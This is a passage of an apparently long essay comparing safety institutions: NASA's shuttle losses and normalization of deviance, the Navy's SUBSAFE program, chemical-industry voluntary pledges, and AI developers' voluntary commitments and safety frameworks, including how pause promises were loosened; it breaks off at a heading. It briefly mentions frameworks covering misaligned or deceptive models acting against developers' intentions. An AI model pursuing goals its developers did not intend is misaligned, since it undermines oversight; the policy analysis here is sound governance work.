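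The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather, because cold makes rubber slower to seal. They did not want to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's own managers withdrew the recommendation. It was about 36°F when *Challenger* took off.

Foam insulation had a similar history. NASA's requirements said that the shuttle's large external fuel tank must not shed debris that could hit the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. The tank shed foam anyway on at least 65 of the 79 missions for which investigators later found usable pictures. Because the damaged orbiters kept returning safely, NASA began treating the damage as a maintenance issue. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters, and NASA launched again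 before determining the cause. In January 2003, on the second flight after that, foam from the same part of the tank struck *Columbia*'s left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not try to get them. *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth on February 1.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the O-ring decisions and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. Vaughan's term for what happened is the normalization of deviance. By "deviance" she meant a departure from what the design was supposed to do, and she found the same sequence again and again:

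1. Engineers find a sign of danger, such as a burned O-ring.
2. They officially acknowledge that the risk is higher than they thought.
3. They examine the evidence and find a reason to think that the damage will stay within limits.
4. They formally accept the risk, so damage of that size now counts as normal.
5. The shuttle flies and returns safely, which seems to confirm their reasoning.

The next burned O-ring then looks alarming only if it is worse than the last one. Each step is small, and nobody ever has to approve the whole change from "no erosion" to "erosion on most flights". This resembles the moving-light groups, except that NASA's engineers drifted away from a sound standard and wrote down their reasons at every step.

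Vaughan's most contested claim is that hardly anyone broke the rules. The presidential commission on *Challenger* had described a flawed decision process, in which managers under schedule pressure failed to tell their superiors about Thiokol's objections. If that was right, better managers might have saved the crew. Vaughan thought that conscientious people following NASA's procedures would probably have made the same choice, because the procedures themselves had produced the belief that the joint was safe. Schedule pressure matters in both accounts. *Columbia* is fairly strong evidence for Vaughan's, because a largely different group of managers repeated nearly the same sequence with a different part after NASA had reformed its safety organization.

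### The Columbia board's comparison

NASA was already studying SUBSAFE when it lost *Columbia*. NASA and the Navy had begun comparing their safety practices in August 2002, and 40 Navy staff were at the Kennedy Space Center for briefings the week *Columbia* launched from there. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made its own comparison in its August 2003 report.

| | SUBSAFE | Shuttle program before the loss of *Columbia* |
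|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Clear, with few exceptions | Clear, but with 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle |
| Who grants exceptions | A technical authority outside the program | The program itself |
| Who checks | A separate office that audits compliance | Safety staff who depended on the program for much of their funding |
| Past accidents | Yearly training on the *Thresher* | No regular training built around NASA's own accidents |

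More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to control requirements and all waivers. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

The comparison is a little unfair to NASA. A submarine fleet does much the same work for decades with designs that change slowly, while the shuttle was close to an experimental vehicle and had flown only 113 times. An independent authority that took the debris requirement literally would have had to ground the shuttle. The problem was also hard to fix. In July 2005, the first shuttle to fly after the accident lost another large piece of foam, and the next one did not fly for about a year. Still, NASA could have stopped flights at any point in the 1980s and 1990s, but nobody in the shuttle program had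 both the power and the incentive to do so.

### Thirty-two years of false steel tests

SUBSAFE's audits missed a serious fraud. From 1985 to 2017 Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness test results for steel castings used in submarine hulls. Prosecutors counted at least 240 affected batches, about half of the high-strength steel the foundry made for the Navy. The fraud began in the year the Navy set up its independent audit office and ended when a colleague noticed altered records.

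Thomas pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced her to two and a half years in prison in 2022. The foundry's owner, Bradken, had already agreed to pay $10.9 million. Thomas told investigators that she had changed some failing results because she thought it "stupid" to require a test at −100°F. She considered the requirement troublesome and arbitrary. Requirements of that kind soon disappeared from the laboratory groups, but she couldn't get rid of this one, so she falsified results instead.

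Certification had depended on signed records, and the person signing them was making up the numbers. An auditor comparing those records with the requirements would have found nothing wrong. Retesting samples of the steel in a different laboratory would have been much more likely to expose her. No submarine is known to have failed because of the castings, but the Navy had to spend money making sure the affected boats were safe.

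The case also shows how much an internal program can depend on law. Navy officials can stop using a supplier or refuse to certify a submarine, but they cannot send anyone to prison. The SUBSAFE requirements were part of a contract, so a false certificate was fraud against the government, and prosecutors could act on it.

### Which features did the work

Written criteria alone cannot explain the difference, since NASA had them too. Its rules on debris and O-rings were clear enough that anyone could see flights were breaking them. Writing a standard down keeps the original available after memories have changed. The Navy's reviewers could compare what shipyards were doing in the mid-1980s with the manual, whereas the newcomers in the dark room had no record of the light's true position.

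The separate technical authority is the strongest candidate for the decisive safeguard, because it is the clearest difference between the two organizations and it interrupts Vaughan's sequence at the fourth step, where someone has to accept the risk. A technical expert gains nothing by accepting that risk and has to answer for the decision, whereas a program manager gets a launch. An AI developer's internal review body would need to be equally independent of whoever sets the release date. But the Navy adopted its safeguards together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

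Audits helped to catch a slow decline that affected many people, but they missed one careful liar for three decades. They seem best suited to the problem that most threatens informal norms, which is honest people gradually doing less.

In annual training, Navy staff watch a video about the *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, with a reminder that people were dying as it happened. Nobody has measured what this adds. The experiments offer some indirect support, since reasons helped players keep their conventions. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, new norms emerged when people passed statements that something was dangerous along chains of four. But stories lose details when people retell them, as the psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed in 1932. Staff therefore still need the manual to know which joints to test, even if the recording can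 keep them afraid of flooding.

Sullivan also mentioned briefly that many of the designers and senior managers, from both the contractors and the Navy, routinely go to sea on each submarine for its trials. This gives them a personal interest in whether the pipe joints hold. Shuttle managers had no such interest in the O-rings, and few people who approve an AI system's work will ever have one in the result.

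SUBSAFE has also faced less pressure than most AI safeguards. No president has campaigned against submarine safety, and shipyards cannot win business by skipping certification, because the Navy is their only customer and requires it. But the program is vulnerable to budget cuts. The shuttle program lost about 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before *Columbia*, and NASA cut safety staff along with other jobs. The Navy has had a milder version of this problem. From 1998, the command that runs SUBSAFE hired more than 1,000 engineers to replace an aging workforce, but so many others left that the net gain was only 300. Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that he was still worried about having enough qualified people to check the work.

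## How far companies keep voluntary pledges, from chemicals to AI

The Navy can keep a submarine in port if its safety records are incomplete, but nobody has that kind of power over a company that breaks a voluntary pledge. A company that keeps its pledge may also lose business to a rival that doesn't. The best evidence on how companies behave under these conditions comes from chemicals. Since 1987, US law has required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year, whether or not they have promised to cut them. Researchers can therefore compare the releases of companies that made a pledge with those of companies that didn't.

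### The 33/50 program

In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. The 33/50 program was named for its national targets, which were cuts of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995 from 1988 levels. Each company set its own goal. The EPA offered certificates and good publicity but had no penalty for companies that refused to join or later dropped out, according to Vidovic and Khanna's *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (2011).

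The program was a success by the EPA's figures. The EPA (1999) reported that releases, including waste sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal, fell from 1.5 billion pounds in 1988 to 748 million in 1994, so industry reached the 50% target a year early. Nearly 1,300 companies had joined, and they accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 total. The EPA could measure the pledges of 779 companies against the 1988 figures, and 593 of them (76%) met or beat their goals. The other 186 had promised to cut 54 million pounds but cut only 14 million. Participants as a group cut their releases by 64% between 1988 and 1995, while companies that never joined cut theirs by 40%.

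It is much less clear that the program caused these cuts. The EPA measured reductions from 1988, three years before it asked companies for pledges. According to a National Academies Press volume, companies got credit for any reduction between 1988 and 1990, whatever the reason. The largest cuts came from the US phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, which an international treaty required, but releases of the other listed chemicals also fell by half.

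EPA totals show that the companies that later joined the program were already cutting their releases by 10.8% a year between 1988 and 1990, before it existed, against 3.6% at other companies. From 1990 to 1995 the rates were 14.6% and 8.5%. Participants were still cutting faster, but the other companies had sped up slightly more. By this rough measure, joining was mainly a sign that a company was already cleaning up. The comparison could hide a real effect, however, if the program made stricter regulation look more likely. An EPA working paper (2016) notes that such a threat would affect every polluter, including those that did not take part.

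More careful studies disagree about whether the 33/50 program reduced chemical releases. Vidovic and Khanna compared 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined, and found that a plant's own commitment made no detectable difference to its releases. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also looked at individual plants but included those of companies outside the program, and found that participants cut releases significantly faster. Some companies may have ordered cuts at all their plants, including those that had made no commitment of their own. If so, the first study would have missed part of the program's effect, which could explain the disagreement.

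### Responsible Care

The chemical industry wrote its own code of conduct after the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of the American public viewed the industry favorably, down from 30% in 1980. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the code, Responsible Care, in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code listed more than 100 management practices but did not require any particular level of emissions. Members had to keep reducing their waste, but a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Chief executives signed a self-assessment every year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had not expelled any by the time researchers first measured the results.

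In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tracked 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members, and they owned roughly a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated what a plant would normally emit given its size and product, so in effect they compared paint factories with other paint factories.

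Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the program began, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, but that test depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying the code had done harm and more confident that it had not helped. They suspected that membership served as a "smoke screen", because a careless company could point to the same code as a careful one.

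Companies chose whether to join, which makes the comparison difficult. If those with the hardest pollution problems joined, the program would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, pressure from regulators on a Dow plant in New Jersey might push Dow to join. Its Louisiana plant would then become a member too, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution.

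They applied this method to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the program. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so membership canceled out roughly four years of progress. The estimate depends on the method. An earlier version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, measured pollution per employee at 2,735 plants and found no effect on average, though some calculations showed increases of 7–9%. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution overall.

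The same researchers found a far more favorable result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different statistical method gave a smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The results for accidents and emissions probably differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbors. A code that spreads good methods may be enough when companies already want to prevent the harm.

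In 2005 the association made outside certification mandatory, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. The requirement does not seem to have reduced emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared member plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, and found no discernible effect on emissions among 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

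The auditors checked whether each company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but not how much its plants emitted, so a company with excellent paperwork and unchanged pollution could pass. An outside audit of an AI developer could have the same weakness if the auditor only confirmed that the developer had a procedure for human review and never tested whether the reviewers caught anything.

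King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the US nuclear industry's self-regulation, which Joseph Rees credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear operators also had a voluntary association, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", stood behind it. The association twice passed its own assessments of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

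### Soft law for AI before ChatGPT

Most early soft law for AI had no body like that commission behind it. For a survey published in 2021, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University collected 634 programs published between 2001 and 2019, most of them from 2017 to 2019. They report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that about 30% of the programs publicly mention an enforcement or implementation mechanism.

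In *Soft law 2.0*, Gutierrez and Marchant defined a mechanism broadly, counting staff training, a budget and an internal "champion" as well as verification by outsiders. The share of programs that someone independent could enforce must therefore be well below 30%, although some organizations may have mechanisms that they do not publicize. Many programs also contained little that anyone could enforce. Recommendations, strategies and statements of principle made up 79% of the collection, and voluntary bans or moratoria only 2%.

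### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- attack their own models to find dangers, and have outsiders do the same (red-teaming);
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
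- protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy;
- reward outsiders who report security flaws;
- help people recognize AI-generated audio and images;
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
- carry out research on risks to society;
- use AI to address major problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies set no deadlines but said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. The commitments have been durable in the sense that no company withdrew them when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but companies can easily leave a promise in place when nobody monitors whether they keep it.

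Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the pledge's own wording, and answered them from what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

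The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The original seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Individual questions varied even more:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report the model's capabilities | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
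| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every type of risk on the list | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real authority or resources | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best where the promise matched their commercial interests. Every company described its models' capabilities, which is also advertising, as Wang and colleagues point out. The pledge to join a forum was also easy to keep, because all 16 companies belonged to the same government-run consortium. The 92% average for labeling AI-generated content is somewhat inflated, because half of the companies did not make audio or image models and passed automatically. The other half still averaged 84%.

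Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17% and a zero for 11 of them. These scores are also the hardest to interpret, because a developer has strong commercial reasons to stop anyone from stealing its model and good security reasons not to describe its defenses. Some of the companies that scored zero may therefore have tight but undisclosed security. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could in principle keep the other seven and still score badly.

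The method could also overstate how well a company kept its promises. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any adequate step toward a promise, even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. The scores therefore measure what outsiders can see, which may be more or less than what a company does. They also don't show what the companies would have done without the pledge. The chemical studies could estimate that because the law required every factory to report the same figures.

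### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next round of pledges, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, was more specific. AI companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models and to set thresholds in advance for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

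Nine months after that deadline, eight of the 20 companies, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The other 12 had, a compliance rate of 60% on a promise that a company could keep by posting a document on its website. The pledge also does not account for all 12, since Anthropic and OpenAI had first versions before Seoul.

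A published framework may still commit a company to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 documents on 65 criteria drawn partly from established practice in fields like aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more concerned that the wording was often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. A company can therefore meet the Seoul deadline even if outsiders can't check its more important promises, including its promise not to release a dangerous model.

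Nobody seems to have repeated either count in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert overview published in February, cites the White House scores and an assessment of the frameworks, both from 2025. AI companies have released many new models since Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, so today's scores could be quite different.

### The Paris Call

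The newest voluntary pledge is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an initiative of French President Emmanuel Macron that six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. As Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, they promised mechanisms for shutting AI systems down, which bears directly on human oversight. They also promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

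The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lacked teeth, according to CeSIA, a French AI safety group. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and in those respects is weaker than the Seoul commitments. It describes protecting citizens as "our collective responsibility", so if the alerts never arrive, it will be hard to say which signatory failed. It is too early to judge compliance, but a researcher scoring it would first have to invent the criteria, as Wang and colleagues largely had to.

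### The case for soft law

Marchant knows of these weaknesses and still prefers soft law for AI. *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021) starts from the "pacing problem", that technology changes faster than legislatures can act. Marchant recalls people insisting about 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet the United States still had no law specific to it. Soft law is quicker to write and easier to drop if it fails. It also applies across borders and can gain legal force over time, as when courts hold a company liable for ignoring principles that the rest of its industry follows.

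The White House obtained its first seven signatures on voluntary AI pledges less than eight months after the release of ChatGPT, much sooner than any US statute on AI safety could have passed. But companies can sign a pledge quickly and still be slow to act on it, as the missing Seoul frameworks show.

A second advantage is expertise. Liu (2026) writes in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that government agencies often lack the staff and technical knowledge to regulate AI, and that companies that help write the rules have less reason to fight them. The chemical companies knew their own plants, which may explain why Responsible Care reduced accidents, but they also used their control of the code to leave out any target for emissions.

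Voluntary pledges have so far had less international reach in practice than on paper. It was an achievement for the Seoul commitments to include Chinese developers that no American law could have bound, but those developers did not publish the frameworks the commitments called for. Neither of the two leading AI powers has joined the Paris Call.

The strongest argument for soft law is that it can serve as a trial run for binding rules. Liu's example is a voluntary cybersecurity framework that a US standards agency published in 2014. Federal auditors began using its categories in 2016, and in 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to adopt it. An agency that adopted it poorly risked losing part of its technology budget. Several states later gave companies that followed such standards a legal defense after a data breach. For most private companies, though, the framework is still voluntary.

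President Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights took a similar path but failed. It began in 2012 as a set of voluntary principles that Obama said he wanted Congress to make law. Industry and privacy groups both criticized the administration's 2015 draft bill, which never found a sponsor. Liu attributes the difference to the White House's ability to pressure federal agencies through their budgets, a form of control it didn't have over Facebook.

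AI pledges have had some success as trial runs for binding rules, since recent laws require certain developers to publish the kind of framework they had promised in Seoul. Liu hopes for something similar from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026. Under the order, developers can voluntarily submit unreleased models for a government risk assessment up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. Liu thinks the government could use federal contracts, which AI companies want, to hold developers to such reviews.

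Marchant argues that companies often follow soft law to avoid stricter rules. The nuclear operators had that incentive, and so did the video-game publishers who created their own age ratings to keep the government out. Trump's order weakens that incentive by explicitly ruling out mandatory licensing of AI models. A developer that declines the review loses some goodwill and perhaps a contract, but the order gives it no reason to fear a compulsory one later.

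## AI developers' own safety frameworks

Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety framework since September 2023. The early ones committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not good enough. The latest version, from July 2026, requires a delay in only two situations, and both depend on what rivals are doing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made some of their safeguards conditional on those of competitors. None of the companies needed outside approval for these changes.

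Each framework matches dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, with safeguards the developer is supposed to have in place before going further. Anthropic published the first such framework, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

### The promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work could not keep up, a line PC Gamer quoted after the company dropped it. By May 2025 the promise was more precise. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a level of security called ASL-3 for models with certain dangerous capabilities. ASL-3 was meant to stop criminals, terrorists and most other attackers from stealing a model's weights. If a model in training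 became equally capable before that security was ready, Anthropic would pause the training. It also promised to delete the weights of a model it could not protect, though it expected to do so rarely.

Even the strict version of Anthropic's promise included an exception, in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. The board could also rewrite the whole promise.

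Anthropic had also loosened some details. After the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted several lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late. The company judged the risk to be minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. That explanation is reasonable, since hurried tests can miss things. But the change also resembles what Vaughan found at NASA, where a small breach and a good reason led to a looser limit, although a late test is far less serious than a burned O-ring.

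In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard so that it no longer required protection against "sophisticated insiders", such as employees with standing access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that few employees could steal one. Eight days after the change, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard. Even if the reasoning was sound, a company that relaxes a standard just before having to meet it will look as if it is changing the rule to suit its product.

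### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed in 2025

Under the Preparedness Framework it introduced in December 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025, it replaced that scale with two capability thresholds (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A model with "high" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must sufficiently minimize that risk before release. A model with "critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development.

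Fortune (2025) somewhat overstated the change in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework when it reported that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously refused to go above "medium". The old grade measured the risk left after safeguards, while the new one measures capability before them, so a very capable model with strong safeguards could have passed under both versions. A more serious problem is that OpenAI itself decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. AI Lab Watch's main complaint in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was that the new text did not specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked, and so committed it to little. AI Lab Watch still considered the new version clearly better than the old one, partly because it prominently covered the danger from misaligned models (those pursuing goals their developers did not intend)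 inside the company.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it could deal with the problem by restricting political uses and monitoring for violations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, since the 2023 version of the framework had described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting on a belief against their interests. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own list in September 2025.

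Google DeepMind's changes to its promise about pausing were subtler. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, the company said that if a model neared a danger threshold before safeguards were ready, it would put development or deployment on hold or take other steps, such as running more precise tests. In the February 2025 version, it said its response "may" involve a hold. That revision weakened the promise but strengthened other parts of the framework by adding recommended security levels and an approach to deceptive models.

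The 2025 text was still the basis of OpenAI's approach to severe risks in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to meet new legal requirements. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, and no pledge required it to tell the public so quickly. It has since released GPT-6 Astra, so it presumably decided either that its safeguards were sufficient or that the model fell short of the critical threshold. The 2025 text leaves both judgments to the company.

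### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following" those recommendations alone, because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

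Press reports described the pause promise as gone, which is nearly right. An appendix still requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
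- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then wait until it has reduced risk at least as much as they have.

The appendix requires no delay when a careless rival is close behind. Competition puts the most pressure on a safeguard in that situation, so a firm promise would have mattered most there. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, it "would strongly consider" doing so, but it would be hard to show that the company had broken that commitment.

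Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the February rewrite as a broken commitment, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic appears to have kept the promise while it was in force, but the promise was not durable, because the company withdrew it by its normal procedure before any model had forced a pause. Its models were getting closer to the thresholds, however. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do all the work of a junior researcher.

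The companies' clauses about rivals differ in how much they allow and what they ask in return:

| Framework | When it applies | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a model with high or critical capability without comparable safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid adding meaningfully to overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
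| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Hold back some of its own | No specific conditions |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Any time outside the two situations in the appendix | Proceed without meeting its recommendations for the industry | Get approval from two oversight bodies if the comparison with rivals is a major part of its case |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most demanding conditions of the four, but OpenAI could easily stay more protective than a reckless competitor, so the least careful company in the industry could end up setting OpenAI's standard. No company appears to have publicly invoked one of these clauses.

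### What Anthropic added, and who approves changes

Anthropic's rewrite also added duties, mostly to disclose information. The company must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it has crossed the threshold for automated research and has cut important information from the public version, an outside expert must review the full text and publish an assessment. Anthropic also sets public safety goals, and it has met some of them even though it does not treat them as hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, almost three months early, after expressing only "moderate confidence" that it could.

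Later revisions strengthened some oversight provisions and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it required itself to disclose every redaction, but the same revision narrowed the right to see the complete report from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share more widely in a growing company.

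Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy has stayed almost the same. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The trust can object but cannot block the change, so it is not yet the kind of second decision-maker that made safeguards durable in the survival calculation. However, both the board and the trust must approve any risk report that justifies going ahead mainly on the grounds that other companies' models are just as risky. At OpenAI, a group of safety staff makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, though the board can overrule them. Google DeepMind also controls its own framework.

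### A threshold met in November

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated research. Its policy defines this as AI progress at double the normal pace, where automation plausibly caused much of the increase and further acceleration is likely. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the disclosure in an amended filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, but found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based its judgment on what it expected from future models and did not think its newest model had met the threshold by itself.

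At a similar threshold, the 2025 policy required at least enough security to stop a government from stealing the model. In that policy, Anthropic also promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without the required safeguards. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, near-complete logging of its AI development, more thorough tests of its models' goals and behavior, and reports with outside review. The policy now places protection against government hackers among its recommendations for the industry. The two versions measure progress differently, so Anthropic might not have crossed the old threshold yet. If it had, the 2025 policy could have required a pause, which the current policy probably does not.

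Whether a company has crossed such a threshold can be a close call. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner describes a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had access to the full report. METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that view. Anthropic had revised the definition on July 8 to clarify that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if AI had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later, but the revision shows how much such a judgment depends on definitions that the company writes.

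The outside review made it easier to notice a problem, though METR could not tell the public everything it knew. Anthropic redacted some forecasts for future models, which were central to its November decision. The decision became public in a document required by securities law, and a company that misleads investors in such a document can face penalties.

### A game with two companies

A simple game shows why a company might drop a safeguard it considers worthwhile. Suppose two AI companies each decide whether to keep a costly safeguard, such as a month of outside testing before every release. The table gives their earnings in invented units, with company A's first.

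| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps it** | 60, 60 | 30, 80 |
| **A drops it** | 80, 30 | 40, 40 |

If company B keeps the safeguard, company A earns 60 by keeping it and 80 by dropping it. If B drops it, A earns 30 by keeping it and 40 by dropping it. A therefore earns more by dropping the safeguard whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both drop it and earn 40, although each would have earned 60 if both had kept it. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or misunderstands the danger.

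A penalty can change the result, but voluntary frameworks carry no fine. A company that drops the safeguard alone gains 20, so both companies will reliably keep it only if the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught) exceeds 20. If the expected penalty is between 10 and 20, one company would keep the safeguard while the other dropped it. A fine of 100 works only if inspectors catch more than one violation in five, and a fine of 1 never works, even if they catch every violation.

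The best argument for clauses about rivals also comes from this game. If A can credibly threaten to drop its safeguard as soon as B does, B has less reason to drop its own, because it can expect to earn 80 only briefly and 40 after that. But the threat works only if each company can see what the other is doing. If A wrongly concludes that B has cut its testing, A may cut its own, and B may then do the same. The danger grows with the number of companies. If each of the 12 companies with a framework independently had a 95% chance of keeping a safeguard, there would be only a 54% chance that all of them kept it.

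### What repetition, reputation and staff change

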